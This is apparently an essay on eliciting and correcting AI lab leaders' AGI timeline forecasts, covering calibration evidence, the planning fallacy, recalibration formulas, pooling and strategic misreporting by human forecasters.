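The seed questions should be close to the leader's field but not ask for facts the leader knows by heart. Examples are how many days passed between a rival's announcement of its last model and general release, or how many megawatts a particular data centre drew last quarter. For each, the leader gives a low figure, a high figure, a best guess and a confidence level. If the leader is 80% sure of all eight ranges, six or seven should contain the true value. Five is no cause for alarm, since a perfectly calibrated person would get five or fewer about 20% of the time. The same person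 would get three or fewer only about 1% of the time. Eight questions can therefore detect gross overconfidence and little else, and if there is time for only three, they are just practice. Sending the questions in advance would save time, but the leader's staff may then answer them.

The interviewer shouldn't mention any year until the leader has given the earliest and latest plausible dates. The model question contains a year, 31 December 2029, so its numerical part has to wait until the leader has given a median, which it can then check. The interviewer should also avoid lists of year brackets. When O'Hagan asked people how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics, they gave "less than 60" an average probability of 7.7%. When he split that bracket in two, the halves added up to 10.4%. The sample was small, but the result fits older research in which people spread probability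 over whatever categories they see. A list with four brackets before 2030 and one after would probably push a leader toward early dates.

A range of dates and a confidence level don't fully define a probability distribution. Hemming and colleagues warn that the IDEA format was not designed to produce one on its own, and timelines are harder because the event may never happen. If the leader is 80% sure that the event will fall between the earliest and latest dates, the interviewer should ask how the other 20% divides between "sooner" and "later or never". If it divides evenly, the earliest date is the 10% point on the cumulative curve, the latest is the 90% point, and the median gives a third.

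The interviewer next asks the leader for reasons. Hanea and Nane describe protocols in which experts think of all the reasons a probability might be low, then all the reasons it might be high, before settling on a best estimate. In part (c) of the model question, the interviewer already asks how the deadline could pass without the event. The interviewer can ask the same about the latest plausible date, then ask the leader to imagine that the event happened next summer and explain what everyone had missed. Here this step comes after the leader has given a median, so it can only improve the second estimate.

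The interviewer also waits until after the first estimate to ask about past projects, because experts can anchor on background information even when it is irrelevant. Hemming and colleagues hold such material back until the discussion for this reason. The leader might then list the company's last five projects that had an internal deadline, with planned and actual finishing dates. This partly corrects for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

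Of the steps borrowed from IDEA, the second estimate works least well in an interview. In IDEA, people revise their estimates after seeing other experts' figures and hearing their arguments, but a leader who has heard only an interviewer has less to learn from. The interviewer can bring two or three written estimates from outside experts, with reasons but without names, and show them after recording the leader's first figures. The interviewer should keep both the first and the revised figures, because a large revision suggests that the leader had not thought much about the question.

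### A worked example

Suppose the interview takes place in October 2026. The leader's earliest plausible date is the end of 2027 and the latest is the end of 2036. The leader is 80% sure the date falls in that range, splits the remaining 20% evenly between earlier and later dates, and puts the median at the end of 2029. The curve therefore passes through 10% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2029 and 90% by the end of 2036.

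These figures sound modest and sensible, and it's hard to object to any of them. They are easier to judge as yearly chances, meaning the probability that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. If the probability is P₁ at one date and P₂ at a date n years later, and the yearly chance is constant in between, it equals

1 − [(1 − P₂) / (1 − P₁)]^(1/n).

The chance that the event has not happened yet is 90% at the end of 2027 and 50% at the end of 2029. The ratio is 0.556 and its square root is 0.745, so in 2028 and 2029 the yearly chance that the event happens, if it has not already, is about 25%. Over the next seven years, the chance that it has not happened falls from 50% to 10%. That ratio is 0.2 and its seventh root is 0.795, so the yearly chance is about 20%.

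A yearly chance is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before then. A one-in-four yearly chance for 2029 means that, seen from today, the probability of the event happening in 2029 is only 17%, because there is a one-in-three chance that it will have happened by the end of 2028. Leaders and interviewers can easily confuse the two probabilities, so the interviewer should describe the situation in full: "Suppose it is New Year's Day 2029 and this still hasn't happened. You are telling me there is a one-in-four chance that it happens before the next New Year. Does that sound right?"

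The interviewer should first ask the leader to explain the start of the curve. A 10% chance over the 15 months to the end of 2027 is about 8% a year, so the yearly chance triples on 1 January 2028. There may be a good reason, such as a data centre that opens that winter, or the leader may have picked 10% because it sounded small enough. If the leader has a particular system in mind for 2029, the interviewer should also ask for a figure at the end of 2028, since a 10% chance in 2028 followed by 38% in 2029 would fit the same three answers.

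The fall from 25% to 20% after 2029 is less of a problem. A leader may believe that present methods will either work soon or turn out to lack something important. Each year without success then makes the second possibility more likely, so the yearly chance should drop. A leader who expects steady growth in computing power to keep raising the odds would disagree, but holding the yearly chance at 25% would only move the 90% date from the end of 2036 to the middle of 2035, a smaller difference than anyone's intuitions can distinguish.

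Other curves would deserve more of an argument. The table keeps the leader's 10% and 50% dates and changes only the last one.

| 90% by the end of | Yearly chance after 2029 |
|---|---|
| 2031 | 55% |
| 2036 | 20% |
| 2050 | 7% |

If the leader says 2031, they are claiming that if the event hasn't happened by its median date, it will more likely than not happen the following year. If they say 2050, they are claiming that the yearly chance falls from 25% to 7% at the start of 2030. Either could be a considered view, but a leader who named the last date without much thought will probably want to change it.

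The interviewer can also ask for a yearly chance directly and compare it with the curve. Say the leader gives a 5% chance that the event happens during 2030 if it hasn't happened before then. If the chance stayed at 5% a year, the probability would not reach 90% until 2061. The leader then has to raise the 5%, push back the 90% date by decades, or explain why the chance would climb steeply after 2030.

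Medical researchers use a similar check when they ask experts how long patients will live after a trial ends. NICE DSU's *TSD 26*, guidance for health economists in the UK, adapts SHELF to combine judgements about survival (the share of patients still alive at a given time) with judgements about hazard (the rate at which the survivors are dying). Under this method, experts receive training in both and do a practice exercise. The same arithmetic applies to a timeline, with the technology's arrival in place of death. A leader is unlikely to have had that training, which is one reason to read the figures back as a story about New Year's Day.

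### The objection about false precision

McConnell's distrust of percentages that lack a quantitative basis is also common in intelligence work. Mark Lowenthal, in a standard textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". The US National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that it avoided numerical ratings because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". The 25% yearly chance in the worked example is open to the same complaint. It looks like a measurement, but it comes from three guesses a busy person made in a few minutes, and the calculation adds no information.

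Verbal estimates can mislead too. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at about 30% in 1961, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable.

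Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested whether precision carries information, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made about world events. They rounded the forecasts to imitate vaguer language and recalculated the Brier scores. Reducing every forecast to one of two values, as "we believe" and "we don't believe" do, made the average score 31% worse. Using three values, like low, medium and high confidence, made it 12% worse. The seven-step scale of phrases that US intelligence analysts now use made it only 0.7% worse, though for the top 2% of forecasters the loss was 6%.

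So Lowenthal has a point about small differences, at least for ordinary forecasters. Three-quarters of the forecasts were already multiples of five percentage points, and there's no reason to press a leader for anything finer. The large loss comes from using almost no probability scale at all, as leaders usually do when they say "by 2030". But these forecasts were made 76 days ahead on average, and a leader may be able to distinguish fewer levels of probability for an event ten years away.

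Another worry is that numbers impress people and lead them to act too boldly. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, and 1,458 people online. Participants read about proposed operations, such as a raid on a compound in Syria to free hostages. Some read that analysts thought it "likely" that the hostages were there, while others read that analysts put the chance at 65%. Participants then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

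If the numbers had any effect, they made people more cautious. Online, average support for acting was 0.45 points lower when the report used percentages. Among 199 officials who saw only the hostage case, support for acting fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. In the main sample of 208 officials, who read about three operations, support for acting fell by 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers note that caution isn't always the better choice. But none of the groups became more willing to act when the probabilities were given as numbers, as they would have if the objection were right.

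However, the same study found that using numbers can make the people giving the estimates less accurate. The main sample of officials and a separate group of 1,561 people online estimated the chances that various statements were true, some in percentages and some by choosing from seven phrases. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse on average than those who used phrases. Their answers were also more extreme, averaging 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who used phrases. This excess certainty accounted for the difference in accuracy. The 14% figure depends partly on the method used to convert a phrase such as "very likely" into a number for scoring, and under two other methods it was 6% or 8%. Most of the questions were about present facts, so the size of the effect on forecasts is uncertain.

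Asking a leader for a percentage in an interview may, as with those officials, draw out more certainty than the leader has. Going back to phrases would leave the listener to work out what they mean, as Kennedy had to. Percentages mainly hurt the worst estimators. Among officials who scored better than the median, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found no significant difference between percentages and phrases, and they suspected that training or more effort would shrink the bias. In Friedman's later study of 1,894 officials, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, two minutes of training did significantly improve the estimates. An interviewer could fit that into even a 50-minute interview before asking for the first date.

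## How well calibrated officials and executives are, and how to correct their numbers

Two minutes of training helped the officials Friedman studied because they were so overconfident to begin with. His paper *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* draws on 63,130 judgements from 1,894 people at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College and two similar institutions in Canada and Norway. Nineteen groups took his surveys between 2015 and 2023. Almost three-quarters of the participants were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other parts of government. In most groups more than 90% of those invited took part, so the results don't come from a few self-selected volunteers.

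Each official gave a probability for 30 to 40 statements, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Even when officials answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280. Anyone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, and 68% of the officials did worse. They knew something about the subjects, since the statements they rated more likely were more often true. But their overconfidence worsened their scores more than their knowledge improved them. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had moved every answer closer to 50%.

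Rank and experience seem to have done little to reduce overconfidence. When officials said they were 95% certain, they were right 62% of the time. Members of the public who took one of the same surveys online were right 55% of the time. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, which recruited more than 2,000 people to forecast world events, were right about 85% of the time, though on different questions.

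The surveys took about twenty minutes including feedback, or roughly half a minute per question. Officials put more effort into real decisions, so the results measure their intuition, before any staff work has corrected it. The head of a laboratory who gives a date on a podcast is usually relying on intuition too. Only 2,546 of the judgements were forecasts, and officials were even more overconfident on those, though the forecasting questions may have been harder.

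### Why Canadian analysts erred in the other direction

Mandel and Barnes (2014) found nearly the opposite in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. They scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts in a Canadian government intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. In one, an analyst gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The average Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The analysts were underconfident by about eight percentage points on average, meaning that the outcomes they considered more likely happened more often than their probabilities implied.

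Some of this success could have come from leaving out forecasts that were hard to score. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to tell clearly whether the event had happened. When Mandel and Barnes included these by assigning partial outcomes, such as 0.75 for an event that had more or less happened, the average score only worsened to 0.090.

Both studies can be right because they measured different things. Friedman's officials answered alone and quickly, on whatever subjects the survey covered. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew well, their managers reviewed each forecast, and colleagues and other officials often commented. The analysts also had to defend their judgements to sceptical readers. Mandel and Barnes suspect this accountability made them cautious, and the analysts were indeed more underconfident on the questions that mattered most to policymakers.

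Another explanation is that the Canadian questions were easier. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Mandel and Barnes doubt this explanation, because their analysts were more underconfident on the harder forecasts. But a later experiment suggests that accountability can't be the whole explanation either. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel asked 70 Canadian analysts about the populations of large cities, before and after a training course. The surveys were anonymous, so the analysts wouldn't be held accountable for wrong answers, and the researchers expected them to be overconfident.

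The analysts were overconfident on only one of the two kinds of question. When they gave ranges that they were supposed to be 90% sure of, the ranges contained the true population only 56% of the time, averaged over the two tests. When they judged statements true or false and rated their confidence, they were underconfident by an average of 12 points. The same person can therefore be overconfident or underconfident about the same subject, depending on the form of the question.

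A leader's quick answer in an interview is closer to what Friedman studied, while a written estimate that staff have checked is closer to what Mandel and Barnes studied. An interviewer should note which kind of estimate the leader is giving and ask who else worked on it. Interviewers should be especially skeptical of ranges, which are the subject of the largest body of evidence on executives.

### Finance chiefs and the stock market

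Every quarter, researchers at Duke University ask American finance chiefs what the S&P 500 share index will return over the next year. The executives give an expected return, a low figure that they think the return has a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The low and high figures form an 80% range. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey analysed more than 13,300 of these forecasts from 2001 to 2011. The actual return fell within the executives' ranges 36% of the time.

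The executives' average range was 14.5 percentage points wide. The middle 80% of actual one-year returns since 1950 covered 42.2 points, so their ranges needed to be nearly three times as wide. Weak arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the narrow ranges. In one survey, the researchers asked how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it every year. Just over half of the executives came within a year of the right answer, 20, and those who were further off did not give narrower ranges.

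Everyone who answers in the same quarter is predicting the same return, so the 13,300 forecasts depend on only 40 market outcomes, many of them overlapping. A single crash can make a whole quarter's forecasts wrong. None of the 280 executives surveyed in early 2008 gave a range that contained the next year's return, a loss of 47%. But even in the calm period from 2003 to 2006, the ranges contained the return only 59% of the time. The response rate was also low, at 5–8%, although Ben-David and colleagues found no sign that overconfident executives were more likely to answer. They cite a Japanese study in which chief executives' 80% ranges contained the outcome 36% of the time.

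Executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also tended to give narrow ranges for the returns on their own firms' projects. These results may therefore be relevant to a leader forecasting the company's own work, even though finance chiefs don't control the stock market. The link also supports asking a leader seed questions on neighbouring subjects, as long as those questions ask for ranges too.

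*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), a working paper without peer review, extended the data and followed executives who had answered more than once. Experience helped them only a little. From the third quarter of 2011, the executives' ranges contained the actual return only 24% of the time, which brought the figure for the whole period down to 31.5%. The average forecast and the average actual return were both 5.0%, so the forecasts were not biased. An executive can therefore be about right on average and still badly underestimate how far off any single forecast is.

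After a miss, executives widened their next range by about 2 points on average, from a starting width of 12.3 points. At that rate, it would take about 14 misses to reach a realistic width of 40 points. But they added 3 points after their first miss and nothing by their ninth, and those whose ranges contained the return narrowed their next one. The executives who were best calibrated at first widened their ranges by 24% after a miss, while the worst calibrated widened theirs by only 3%.

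Boutros and colleagues attribute this to strong prior beliefs. Someone who is very sure that returns vary little will treat a surprising year as a fluke, and an AI lab leader could do the same with a missed date. Lab leaders also have fewer chances to learn than finance chiefs, who find out every year how their forecasts turned out.

### Dates for one's own projects

A range that is too narrow can be wrong on either side, but the planning fallacy makes people predict completion dates for their own work that are too early. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the fallacy in 1979. People who commit it believe their current project will go as planned even though they know most similar projects have run late. In 1957, the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish it early in 1963, but it opened in 1973, in a scaled-down version.

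Promoters of a large building may give an early date to win approval rather than because they believe it, so Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied people with much less reason to mislead anyone. They asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses when they would hand them in. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but those who finished took an average of 55.5. Both averages exclude four students who had not finished two semesters later, so the true delay was longer. When asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, the students gave an average estimate of 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished by this worst-case date.

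Students who predicted later dates still tended to finish later, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. A leader's dates may likewise be a good guide to which of two projects will finish first, even if both finish late.

In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues told some students that the purpose was to check how accurate their predictions were, but this made no difference. On average, students were 74% sure they would finish their coursework by their predicted time, but only 37% did. When the researchers asked a third group to think aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go, 3% about what might go wrong, and 1% about past problems. Students could remember earlier delays when asked, but tended to blame them on temporary causes.

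The subjects were students with essays and lab reports, which are very different from a research programme with thousands of staff. An AI lab has project managers, who may correct for delays, but it also faces more obstacles nobody has met before. Its leader has the same reasons as the students to think about the plan instead of the past record.

Deadlines complicate the comparison because they can change when people finish. In one experiment, students given one week for a one-hour computer assignment finished in 4.3 days on average, while those given two weeks took 9.1. A leader who announces a target may therefore get the work finished sooner, if what remains mostly takes effort. A deadline helps less when nobody yet knows how to solve the problem.

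### Reference-class forecasting

The usual remedy for the planning fallacy is reference-class forecasting. The forecaster finds a group of similar finished projects, records how long each took, and starts from that distribution instead of trying to work out how the new project will unfold. The forecaster can then adjust the estimate if particular facts about the new project justify it.

Suppose that in October 2026 a leader expects a system to be ready in 24 months. The interviewer has already asked about the company's last five projects with an internal deadline.

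| Project | Planned months | Actual months | Actual ÷ planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| B | 10 | 13 | 1.30 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 1.50 |
| D | 12 | 20 | 1.67 |
| E | 18 | 31 | 1.72 |

The median ratio is 1.50, which turns 24 months into 36 and moves the date from October 2028 to October 2029. The worst ratio, 1.72, gives about 41 months, or March 2030. If the new project is like the other five and nothing else is known about it, there is still a one-in-six chance that its ratio will be higher than 1.72.

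The list must include projects that the company abandoned, since omitting them makes the record look better, as omitting the four unfinished theses did. The planned dates should also be of the same kind as the new one. If the five deadlines were ambitious targets and the 24 months is a sincere forecast, multiplying by 1.50 corrects for optimism that the forecast may not contain.

The leader has to recall the old projects and then use them to make the estimate. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students the computer assignment. One group described similar past assignments before predicting when they would finish, and was still too optimistic. Another group also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that could happen. This group predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. An interviewer can prompt a leader to do the same by asking, "If this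 project overran by as much as your usual one, when would it finish, and what would have caused the delay?"

The students in this group were no longer too optimistic on average, but their individual predictions were no more accurate. Their typical error was 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for students who had received no such prompt. Some predictions were now too late instead of too early. The students would have been much too pessimistic if they had predicted their usual pattern of finishing about a day before the deadline. A reference class is a good starting point, but it can't show whether a particular project will be an exception.

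Choosing a reference class is also hard when the event is AGI. The same company's product launches are plentiful but too easy to be a good comparison, and all attempts to build AGI have failed so far. AI forecasts can also be too late as well as too early. Between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2024, the date by which respondents gave even odds of machines doing every task moved 17 years earlier. If the later respondents are closer to the truth, the earlier ones put the date too late. Reference classes are therefore more useful for forecasting a data centre or the next model than for forecasting AGI.

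### Recalibrating a stated probability

Recalibration means adjusting stated probabilities by a rule that fits past errors. The usual rule works on log-odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a 75% chance has odds of 3 to 1, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. If p is the stated probability and p′ the corrected one,

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p).

If b is below 1, the rule pulls the answers toward the middle, which corrects overconfidence, and if b is above 1, it pushes them away from the middle. The number a moves every answer up or down. If a = 0 and b = 1, the answers stay the same.

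Two points are enough to find both numbers. Friedman's officials were right 57% of the time when they said 90%, and 32% of the time when they said 10%. The logits of 90% and 10% are 2.197 and −2.197, and those of 57% and 32% are 0.282 and −0.754. So

b = (0.282 + 0.754) / (2.197 + 2.197) ≈ 0.24,

a = (0.282 − 0.754) / 2 ≈ −0.24.

The low b reflects the officials' overconfidence. The negative a reflects their tendency to believe whatever statement they are asked about, which also appeared when Friedman reversed his questions. A stated 70% has a logit of 0.847, which the rule converts to −0.036, or about 49%. The rule also predicts that statements rated 80% were true 52% of the time and those rated 95% were true 61% of the time. Friedman reports actual figures of 55% and 62%.

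Mandel and Barnes applied the same formula to their underconfident analysts' forecasts, with a = 0, and found that b = 2.2 worked best. This value reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The table shows both rules applied to the same answers.

| Stated probability | Rule from Friedman's officials | Rule from the Canadian analysts |
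|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 1% |
| 30% | 39% | 13% |
| 50% | 44% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 87% |
| 90% | 57% | 99% |

Correcting a leader's 70% could give 49% or 87%, depending on whose errors the leader is assumed to share. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations to study their own forecasts before copying the correction. They also warn that readers may already discount what a source tells them. If investors routinely add a year or two to a laboratory head's optimistic estimate, and an analyst corrects it before they see it, the estimate will be corrected twice.

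Friedman's rule has a further problem when applied to timelines. In the earlier worked example, it changes the leader's 10%, 50% and 90% to 32%, 44% and 57%. It treats the leader as overconfident that the event won't happen by the end of 2027, so it more than triples the chance that it happens by then. Someone who thinks the leader is too optimistic is unlikely to want that. The rule would also turn a 1% chance of AGI by the end of next month into 21%, which makes no sense for an event that could arrive on any date, because most short periods pass without it.

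The rule fits a particular mix of statements about world affairs, and officials often knew little about these subjects. A leader asked about the company's next system may know much more, and can influence the result. For one leader and one event, the log-odds rule is most useful for testing how much a decision depends on the leader's calibration. If a law would be worth passing whether the probability is 49% or 87%, the legislator doesn't need to know which rule is right.

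A better way to correct dates uses the leader's own answers to the seed questions. Suppose the leader gives even odds that the event will happen by the end of 2029, and is 80% sure it will happen between the end of 2028 and the end of 2031. The leader's 80% ranges contained the true value on only four of the eight seed questions. If errors follow a bell curve, ranges that contain half the answers have to be about 1.9 times as wide to contain 80%. Stretching each side of the median by that factor gives a corrected range from early 2028 to late 2033.

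A perfectly calibrated person would still get four or fewer right about 6% of the time, so an interviewer who allows for luck would stretch the range somewhat less. The interviewer should always publish the leader's original figures beside any corrected ones, because the correction is the interviewer's opinion.

### Calibration training

Training is meant to correct leaders' estimates before they give them. Friedman randomly assigned 689 officials to read a short explanation before their survey and 643 to receive none. The first group read that earlier officials had been overconfident, saw a graph of this, and read that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the untrained group (lower is better).

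That is a large improvement for two minutes of training, but 0.274 is still worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Nearly all the improvement came from more cautious answers, which were 23 points away from 50% on average, compared with 28 points for the untrained officials. Each person took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

The commercial course that Kelly and Mandel tested takes three to four hours and has six video lessons, with repeated tests and feedback on each. It also teaches the equivalent bet, a technique that an interviewer can borrow. If a leader has given a 70% chance that an event will happen by the end of 2029, the interviewer offers an imaginary choice between two bets, each paying $1,000 on 1 January 2030. The first pays if the event has happened, and the second pays if the leader spins a wheel and wins, which has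 a 70% chance. If the leader prefers the wheel, 70% is too high, and if the leader prefers the first bet, it is too low. The interviewer changes the odds on the wheel until the leader has no preference.

After the course, the analysts' ranges were much better calibrated. On the true-or-false questions, they had started out underconfident and became more so. People who improved most on one kind of question were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made analysts less confident, without making them better at judging when they should be less confident. The study had no untrained comparison group, and most analysts took the second test within days of finishing the course.

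Lowering confidence still helps overconfident people, so an interviewer should ask the seed questions first and give the two-minute warning only if the leader's ranges miss too often. A leader whose ranges contain all eight answers may not need the warning, which could make them too cautious.

### Pooling with independent forecasters

Another correction is to average the leader's probability with those of other people, which requires no record of anyone's past errors. Suppose a leader gives a 70% chance of an event happening by the end of 2029, and two outside forecasters give 40% and 30%. The average, or pooled forecast, is about 47%. If the event happens, the three individual Brier scores average 0.313 and the pooled forecast scores 0.284. If it doesn't, they average 0.247 and the pooled forecast scores 0.218. Either way, the pooled forecast's score is lower, and therefore better, by 0.029.

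The Brier score squares the error, so the score of an average forecast is always lower than the average of the separate scores, by exactly the variance of the forecasts. The more the forecasters disagree, the more a listener gains by averaging them instead of picking one at random. The average forecast won't usually beat the best of the three forecasters, but nobody knows beforehand which one that will be.

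Averaging forecasts works best when the forecasters make different mistakes, because it can't remove an error they all share. Outsiders may well make different mistakes from a leader. In the last of their experiments, Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when other people would finish the computer assignment. The observers relied more on how long similar work had taken, and they predicted dates that were too late. If leaders tend to predict dates that are too early for their own projects and outsiders tend to predict dates that are too late, the average should be closer than either.

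The outsiders need to be independent. Two analysts who have read the leader's latest interview may only be repeating a more cautious version of the leader's number, so averaging all three forecasts would mostly count the leader's view three times. Friedman warns that discussion can also push a group toward more extreme views, especially if its members already agree. The interviewer should collect every forecast privately before anyone sees the others.

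Giving the leader's and outsiders' estimates equal weight is also wrong when the leader knows something decisive. If the company's unreleased system has already passed most of the test in the model question, averaging in estimates from outsiders who don't know this would pull a well-founded 90% down. The interviewer can ask the leader for the evidence behind the number and, if the leader agrees, share that evidence with the outsiders without the number. They can then update their estimates and still disagree about what the evidence implies.

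## Why a leader may state a number other than the one believed

Training and recalibration help when a leader makes an honest mistake, but not much when a leader believes 20% and says 50%. Economists call the second case strategic reporting, or choosing a number for its effect on the listener. A record of missed dates can't distinguish the two, because in both cases events happen less often than the leader said they would. But an honest mistake should be about the same size whoever is listening, while a strategic number should change with the audience and with what the leader stands to gain.

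### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a leader believes that an event has probability p and states the probability r. The Brier score will be (1 − r)² or r², depending on whether the event happens, so the leader expects a score of

L(r) = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²,

which multiplies out to

L(r) = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The leader's answer doesn't affect p(1 − p). The other term, (r − p)², is zero when r = p and positive everywhere else, so the leader expects the lowest (best) score by telling the truth. A leader who believes 20% expects a score of 0.16 by saying 20% and 0.25 by saying 50%. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so saying 25% instead of 20% raises the expected score by only 0.0025.

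Now suppose that a higher stated probability also brings the leader something outside the score, such as a better price for the company's shares. Let b be the value of moving the stated probability from 0 to 100%, in the same units as the score. The leader now wants to minimise L(r) − br. The slope of this expression is 2(r − p) − b, which is zero at

r = p + b/2.

With b = 0.6, a leader who believes the probability is 20% will say 50%. The expected score gets worse by 0.09, but the outside benefit grows by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If a high number would hurt the leader, b is negative and the leader understates the probability. The stated number cannot go below 0% or above 100%.

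In this model, the size of the exaggeration depends on b, not p. If a leader's stated number rises from 50% to 60% while b stays the same, the leader's belief has also risen by ten points. A change in the stated number can thus be more informative than the number itself, as long as the leader gave both numbers to similar audiences.

The model also assumes that the leader cares about the score. If the score mattered half as much, the same leader would say 80%. No one scores most leaders' forecasts, and a forecast for 2030 can attract investors years before anyone can check it. Fear of losing credibility presumably keeps leaders from claiming 100%.

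*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes scoring rules that keep experts honest even when they have a stake in the decision their forecast will inform. In the example above, such a rule would have to deduct 0.6 per unit of stated probability to cancel the leader's outside benefit. A company might be able to do this with its own employees if it knew roughly how much they stood to gain. A journalist has no way to measure b for a chief executive or to impose the deduction.

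### Forecasters who can cause or prevent the event

In the derivation, p is fixed, but the head of a laboratory can change it. An honest forecaster expects a score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an event with even odds, 0.09 at either 10% or 90%, and zero, a perfect score, when the outcome is certain. A leader who cared only about the score would therefore want to make the event either certain or impossible, and wouldn't mind which. For example, the leader could cancel the project and forecast 0%.

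A leader who has publicly named a date might rush out a weak version of a product to meet it, or apply a generous standard when deciding whether the company has met it, though nobody would abandon a product just to improve a Brier score. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives the example of a company that runs an internal prediction market on whether a product will be released successfully. Employees who have bet against the release could profit by sabotaging it. Shi and colleagues work out which proper scoring rules avoid rewarding such behaviour, and find that with n forecasters, the organiser may have to pay on the order of n times as much as under a scheme without this protection.

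*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies an expert who recommends a plan and predicts its results. Suppose the best plan has four equally likely outcomes, and a bad plan is certain to fail. Under a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, an honest prediction scores 0.25 on average for the best plan and 1 for the bad one. The expert will recommend the bad plan because its result is easy to predict.

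Oesterheld and Conitzer propose giving or selling the expert shares in the project. An expert with shares wants the project to succeed, and the price the expert will pay for more shares reveals how much the expert thinks the project is worth. But they prove that a scheme that never rewards bad advice can't also give the expert a reason to be honest about the probability of one particular outcome, which is what someone asking for a timeline wants to know. Shares in a laboratory may give its leader a reason to run it well, but not a reason to forecast 2029 accurately. They also align the leader with other shareholders, whose interests may differ from those of a legislator at a hearing.

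Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* avoids part of the problem by having experts compete in a zero-sum contest, where one gains only what another loses. Steering the decision-maker toward a predictable plan then gives an expert no advantage, because it makes forecasting easier for the rival too. This works for experts who only give advice, but a lab leader can also act, and might hurry a release without an outside forecaster knowing about it.

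### Voters and non-voters at the Federal Reserve

Forecasts from the Federal Open Market Committee provide some evidence that officials use forecasts to influence decisions. All 12 regional bank presidents join the committee's discussions and submit forecasts, but only five of them vote at any one time. Tillmann (2011), in *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC*, compared the inflation forecasts of members with and without a vote. Non-voters who favoured tighter policy systematically predicted higher inflation than the consensus forecast, and those who favoured looser policy predicted lower inflation.

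A high inflation forecast supports raising interest rates, so Tillmann concludes that members without a vote used their forecasts to influence policy. *Do FOMC Members Herd?* (Rülke and Tillmann, 2010) tested forecasts from 1992 to 1998 for exaggeration. The Fed then published only the range of forecasts and kept individual ones secret, so members had more reason to impress one another than the public. When a member's inflation forecast was above or below the average of the others, the paper checked whether it had gone too far in that direction. An unbiased forecaster would go too far half the time. Non-voters did so 64% of the time and voters 57%, though the voters' figure could easily be due to chance.

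But the seven-point gap between the groups is barely larger than its standard error of about six points, so this test alone doesn't establish that losing the vote makes people exaggerate. *Regional, Individual and Political Determinants of FOMC Members' Key Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2018) gives Tillmann some support, using data from a longer period, 1992 to 2004. Bank presidents from districts with high unemployment tended to forecast lower inflation, and this regional bias was stronger among those without a vote.

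Some of the disagreement between members is probably sincere. Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2017) found in *The Making of Hawks and Doves* that members' lifetime experience of inflation helped to explain the differences between their inflation projections. Someone who remembers high inflation may favour high interest rates and honestly expect high inflation. But that person should expect just as much inflation in a year with a vote as in a year without one, so comparing voters with non-voters helps to separate sincere differences from strategic ones.

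A better test would follow the same people in and out of voting years. Ehrmann, Tietz and Visser (2022), in *Voting Right Rotation, Behavior of Committee Members and Financial Market Reactions*, point out that Tillmann compared different presidents. They followed individual presidents from 1994 to 2013 and found that the presidents' speeches and remarks at meetings reflected local unemployment more closely in years when they could vote. If presidents had been trying to make up for the loss of a vote, the pattern should have been the reverse. Their study covers speech rather than forecasts, so it doesn't refute Tillmann, but it weakens the general idea that people without a vote argue harder.

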